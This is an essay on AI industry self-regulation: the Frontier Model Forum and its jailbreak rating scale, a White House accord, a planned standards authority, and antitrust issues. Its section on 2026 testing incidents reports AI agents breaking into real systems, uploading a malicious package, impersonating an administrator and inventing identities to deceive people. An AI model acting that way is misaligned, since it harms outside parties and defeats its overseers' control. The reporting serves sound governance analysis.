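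A body that does not lobby can still influence policy. The Forum has sent five public comments to government agencies, and its director told Congress in June 2026 that the industry needed trusted channels for informing the public about AI risks (Meserole (2026)). In its May brief, it recommended that governments define reportable incidents precisely, consult the companies that would have to report, and allow time for proper analysis. This advice is reasonable because regulators can miss a serious report among many trivial ones, but it would also reduce the number of reports the Forum's members have to file. Independent directors would make it easier to believe that the Forum cared more about catching serious incidents than about reducing its members' reporting.

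The Frontier Model Forum's standards are advisory. The most specific is a scale for rating jailbreaks that could help hackers. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that assessors score how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The Forum plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

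A common scale is useful because one company could otherwise call a jailbreak trivial while another calls it grave. However, the Forum announced no deadline for fixing even the worst jailbreaks. Two companies could adopt the scale and find the same dangerous jailbreak, yet one could fix it in two days and the other in two months. Responsible Care's pollution code has the same weakness, but it would be easier to fix here because the Forum could attach a time limit to each rating.

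Other organisations are writing standards too. A committee accredited by ANSI, the American standards institute, began work in 2026 on managing frontier AI risks and invited people from industry, government, universities and campaign groups to take part, according to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The committee works by consensus, which may let the least careful companies keep the standard low, as the National Commission feared in offshore oil. Appia, a separate body, plans to turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can check, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, is also offering to help develop good practice, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) rules out trying to make that practice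 compulsory.

### Inspection, penalties and disclosure

INPO's practice of borrowing inspectors from other members would be awkward for AI companies. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks at Anthropic watching people train a model could learn methods worth billions of dollars.

A joint body could avoid this by employing its own inspectors and barring them from returning to a competitor for a year or two. It should be able to find people who know the work, since researchers already move between the companies. Jacob Coxon, for example, worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, from which he resigned in September 2026.

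The Forum's published descriptions of its work mention no fines, rankings or probation. An expelled company would lose the private warnings but could still sell its models, as xAI does without being a member. No insurer requires Forum membership as a condition of cover, whereas the nuclear operators' mutual requires membership of INPO. The Forum has not yet used the advantage of its small size. INPO managed to embarrass the heads of 26 utilities, and peer pressure should be easier to apply among six chief executives.

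The Forum mostly publishes general knowledge about risks, rather than evidence of how any member performs. It could reveal more without discouraging members from being frank. For example, it could report how many warnings members shared in a year and how many of the most dangerous jailbreaks were still unfixed after 30 days. Outsiders could then see whether sharing warnings led to fixes.

### The 2026 testing incidents

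In 2026, several companies' AI models entered real computer systems during testing. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September, and analysed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Testers had told its Claude models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it saw no attempt to hide what they did.

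Meta confirmed a similar case, which CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) that Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems.

OpenAI had another incident besides the Hugging Face break-in. Its agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for working on tasks together. At one point they made an account that imitated the administrator's name with a Cyrillic letter. According to *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026), OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before it became public. Even the British government's testers had an incident in which agents invented human identities to deceive people.

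Nobody has reported serious injuries from these incidents, so they are closer to the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 than to Three Mile Island. They are the kind of warning an industry body exists to spread. After the first break-in, a body like INPO would have told every developer to check that its test systems could not reach the internet, then sent people to see whether they had. The Forum's members may have warned each other privately, since its agreement covers dangerous autonomous behaviour. If they did, the public cannot know how quickly, or whether anybody checked.

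The incidents had apparently not led to any joint inspection or common reporting duty by early December 2026. A 2025 California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, already required large developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state.

### The White House accord and the planned standards authority

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). They agreed to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, give their oversight staff enough power to stop models hacking into systems, bring in independent auditors, and have a board committee review progress.

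These promises directly address what went wrong that summer. But the White House announced no means of enforcing them, and Trump called them "morally binding". Each company also answers to its own board, so engineers from other companies have no part in checking whether it keeps its promises. The White House has considered giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

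Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a new standards body. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed in July that an American organisation should test the most powerful models before release, with industry paying most of the cost. The three companies were already discussing it before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordination on testing and auditing (The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*). OpenAI confirmed the talks three days later.

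Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays reports that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 and do not seem to have done so yet.

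The AI companies have modeled their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American stockbrokers pay for and must join. The comparison makes the plan look stronger than it is, because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and can overrule its decisions, while the AI companies' body would have no government oversight. The companies originally wanted some, but a draft executive order did not get enough support within the administration.

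| | Frontier Model Forum | White House accord | Planned standards authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Companies** | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as founders |
| **Standards** | Advice and a jailbreak scale | Broad promises about controls and audits | Rules for tests, incident reports and auditors |
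| **Checks** | None | Independent audits | Auditors it certifies |
| **Penalties** | None described | None announced | Undecided |
| **Government's part** | None in running it | Published the accord | None planned |

Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI appear in all three columns. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against the new body (Gold 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*) but signed the accord two weeks later. If Meta and xAI stay out, the members will bear the cost of stricter tests while two large competitors do not.

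### What aviation and nuclear power can teach AI companies

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) is fairly hopeful about bodies like the Forum. It uses regulatory documents, incident statistics, case histories and expert assessments to draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power. From these lessons it develops five recommendations for industry groups and two for national regulators. It concludes that voluntary schemes can do important work in AI because the companies have expertise and resources that would otherwise be hard to apply to new risks.

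That conclusion seems right but incomplete. The researchers also regard industry groups as key to the safety gains in both industries. This is harder to establish for nuclear power because nobody has separated INPO's effect from the NRC's. AI companies have no counterpart to the NRC's resident inspectors, so copying INPO would reproduce only the industry half of the arrangement.

AI methods also change much faster than reactors. INPO can visit a plant every two years because the reactor changes little in that time. An AI company may have replaced its best model more than once over the same period, and a test that was hard for the old model may be useless for the new one. INPO's monitoring between visits is therefore a better example for AI than the visits.

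An inspection just before release could also come too late. The incidents of 2026 happened during testing, and the AI Security Institute warns that risks are now emerging during development. Nuclear inspectors rarely face this problem, because a reactor usually poses little danger before it is switched on.

AI is in some ways an easier case than offshore oil. It has fewer important companies, and a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may well work on another's, so members can learn a lot from each other's failures. But progress would be hard to judge without a long record. The NRC has counted emergency shutdowns and accident precursors in much the same way for decades, while AI companies have not yet agreed on what counts as an incident.

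### RAND's four options

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied the narrower problem of how to get AI companies to protect their models against theft, misuse and tampering in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They examined seven American schemes that enforce security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government, industry and cybersecurity.

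The research found that a scheme needs four things: an organisation with enough authority and expertise, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a way to enforce it. Schemes that were weak in any of these had more security gaps. The Forum has expertise and some material that could become requirements, but it lacks verification and enforcement.

RAND's researchers rated four possible arrangements for AI:

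| Arrangement | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Government standards for all high-risk developers** | High | High | High |
| **Government approval for companies that sell to federal agencies** | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| **Certification by an industry group** | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| **Self-regulation with government help** | Low | Low | Low |

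The researchers based the ratings on their own judgement and did not measure results. The Forum belongs in the bottom row, if anywhere. The planned authority could move the industry up one row, but only if it adopts something like RAND's version of certification, in which a company registers its model and assesses itself, an outside auditor checks the assessment, and a committee reviews the result. The certifying group publishes a register of certified companies. It can suspend a company's certificate and tell the public that the company has failed to comply.

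Mitch and colleagues expect an industry group to set easier standards than a government would, so that companies aren't discouraged from joining. But companies may take rules more seriously if they helped write them. They do not say which approach is better overall. In their view, someone who expects frontier AI to cause a catastrophe should want the arrangement in the top row, while someone less worried could reasonably choose a lighter one.

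### Compulsory membership under a federal supervisor

Thomas, a Harvard law student writing in Lawfare, wants to combine industry expertise with government power. Congress would set up a new agency and require every AI company above certain thresholds, such as for computing power or research spending, to join a self-regulatory body. Thomas suggests that the Frontier Model Forum serve as that body. Each member would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors who would need the agency's approval.

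Under this plan, the Forum would write the safety rules and the agency could reject or change them. Minor updates, such as a new version of a test, could take effect at once, but the agency could suspend them within a set period. FINRA already works this way, and the public and the commission have 60 days to object. Larger changes would need approval first.

If a company's new model scored above a set level on a test of whether it could help make a biological weapon, the company would have to run further tests and send in the results before release. If it released the model without doing so, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the company. If the Forum did nothing, the agency could go to court.

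The plan deals with the free-rider problem better than a voluntary body can, since no large developer could gain an advantage by staying out. It would also let the Forum force a company to stop, which INPO could not do at Peach Bottom.

Stockbrokers are an imperfect precedent. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, and Bernard Madoff ran an enormous fraud among them for years. An AI body might have only a dozen members, each with great political influence. Thomas rightly argues that a dozen companies are easier to watch than 3,000, but each would also find it easier to intimidate its supervisor.

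Thomas also plays down the danger that large companies would write rules to keep out small ones, because training a frontier model already costs billions. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, disagrees. In September 2026 he accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to his largest competitors writing them. Thomas's public comment period and independent directors would partly address this objection, but the planned authority has so far offered neither.

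In April 2026, Thomas called this the most politically realistic route to regulation. Since then, the administration has failed to agree on even an executive order, and Congress is still deadlocked.

### The antitrust dispute

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Hassabis supported the idea. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the subscribers regard this public support as an unlawful agreement among competitors.

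The subscribers will have to show that the companies made an agreement, because four executives can hold the same opinion without one. But the suit points to the riskiest thing an AI safety body could do, which is to have competitors jointly decide to release fewer or later models. Customers would then get less for their money. Sharing a jailbreak or a testing method is much easier to defend.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

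The experts' preference would suit the Forum's present work, which needs little more than reassurance, but it might not be enough for a body that could delay a competitor's model. A small developer that can't sell its model without a certificate could still sue, and would have a serious complaint. A law like the one Thomas proposes would give members more protection, since a public agency would approve the rules. Until such a law passes, the planned authority would face less legal risk if it published test results and left any decision to block a release to the company or the government.

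### The case for and against a voluntary body

Supporters of self-regulation can point out that the government offers few alternatives. A voluntary body can start before Congress agrees on legislation, match AI companies' salaries and update its tests within weeks. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that the companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standards and audits, which a regulator under White House control would not provide. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the September accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions unanswered.

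Opponents doubt that companies will regulate themselves strictly when doing so costs them sales. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the policy group ARI argues that developers should advise on the rules but not write them, because they may benefit from weak oversight. It cites developers that have retreated from safety commitments over the past year. One example is Anthropic's abandoned guarantee, which a voluntary body would have had no power to enforce.

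Both sides have a point, and they are partly arguing about different bodies. The Forum does useful work and places little burden on anyone, and closing it would not get a regulator set up any sooner. But it could not replace a regulator, because it can't find out whether a member's tests are any good or act if they aren't.

The more serious worry is that voluntary schemes will make a government rule less likely. The four-part test for pre-emption gives this only limited support so far. A federal rule seemed possible in the summer of 2026. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration might soon agree on a regulator like FINRA. But the companies planning the standards authority reportedly wanted federal oversight and gave up on it only after the executive order stalled, so they do not seem to have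 offered their own body to stop the order.

The accord is a more plausible case. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" when he announced it, and the test counts that sort of explanation from an official as evidence. But he had opposed legislation before the companies signed anything, so he might have done just as little without the accord. The evidence would be stronger if Congress came close to passing a bill and then dropped it because the companies had promised audits. Members of Congress could avoid relying on such a promise alone by asking for the audit reports and setting a date to act if the companies had not produced them.
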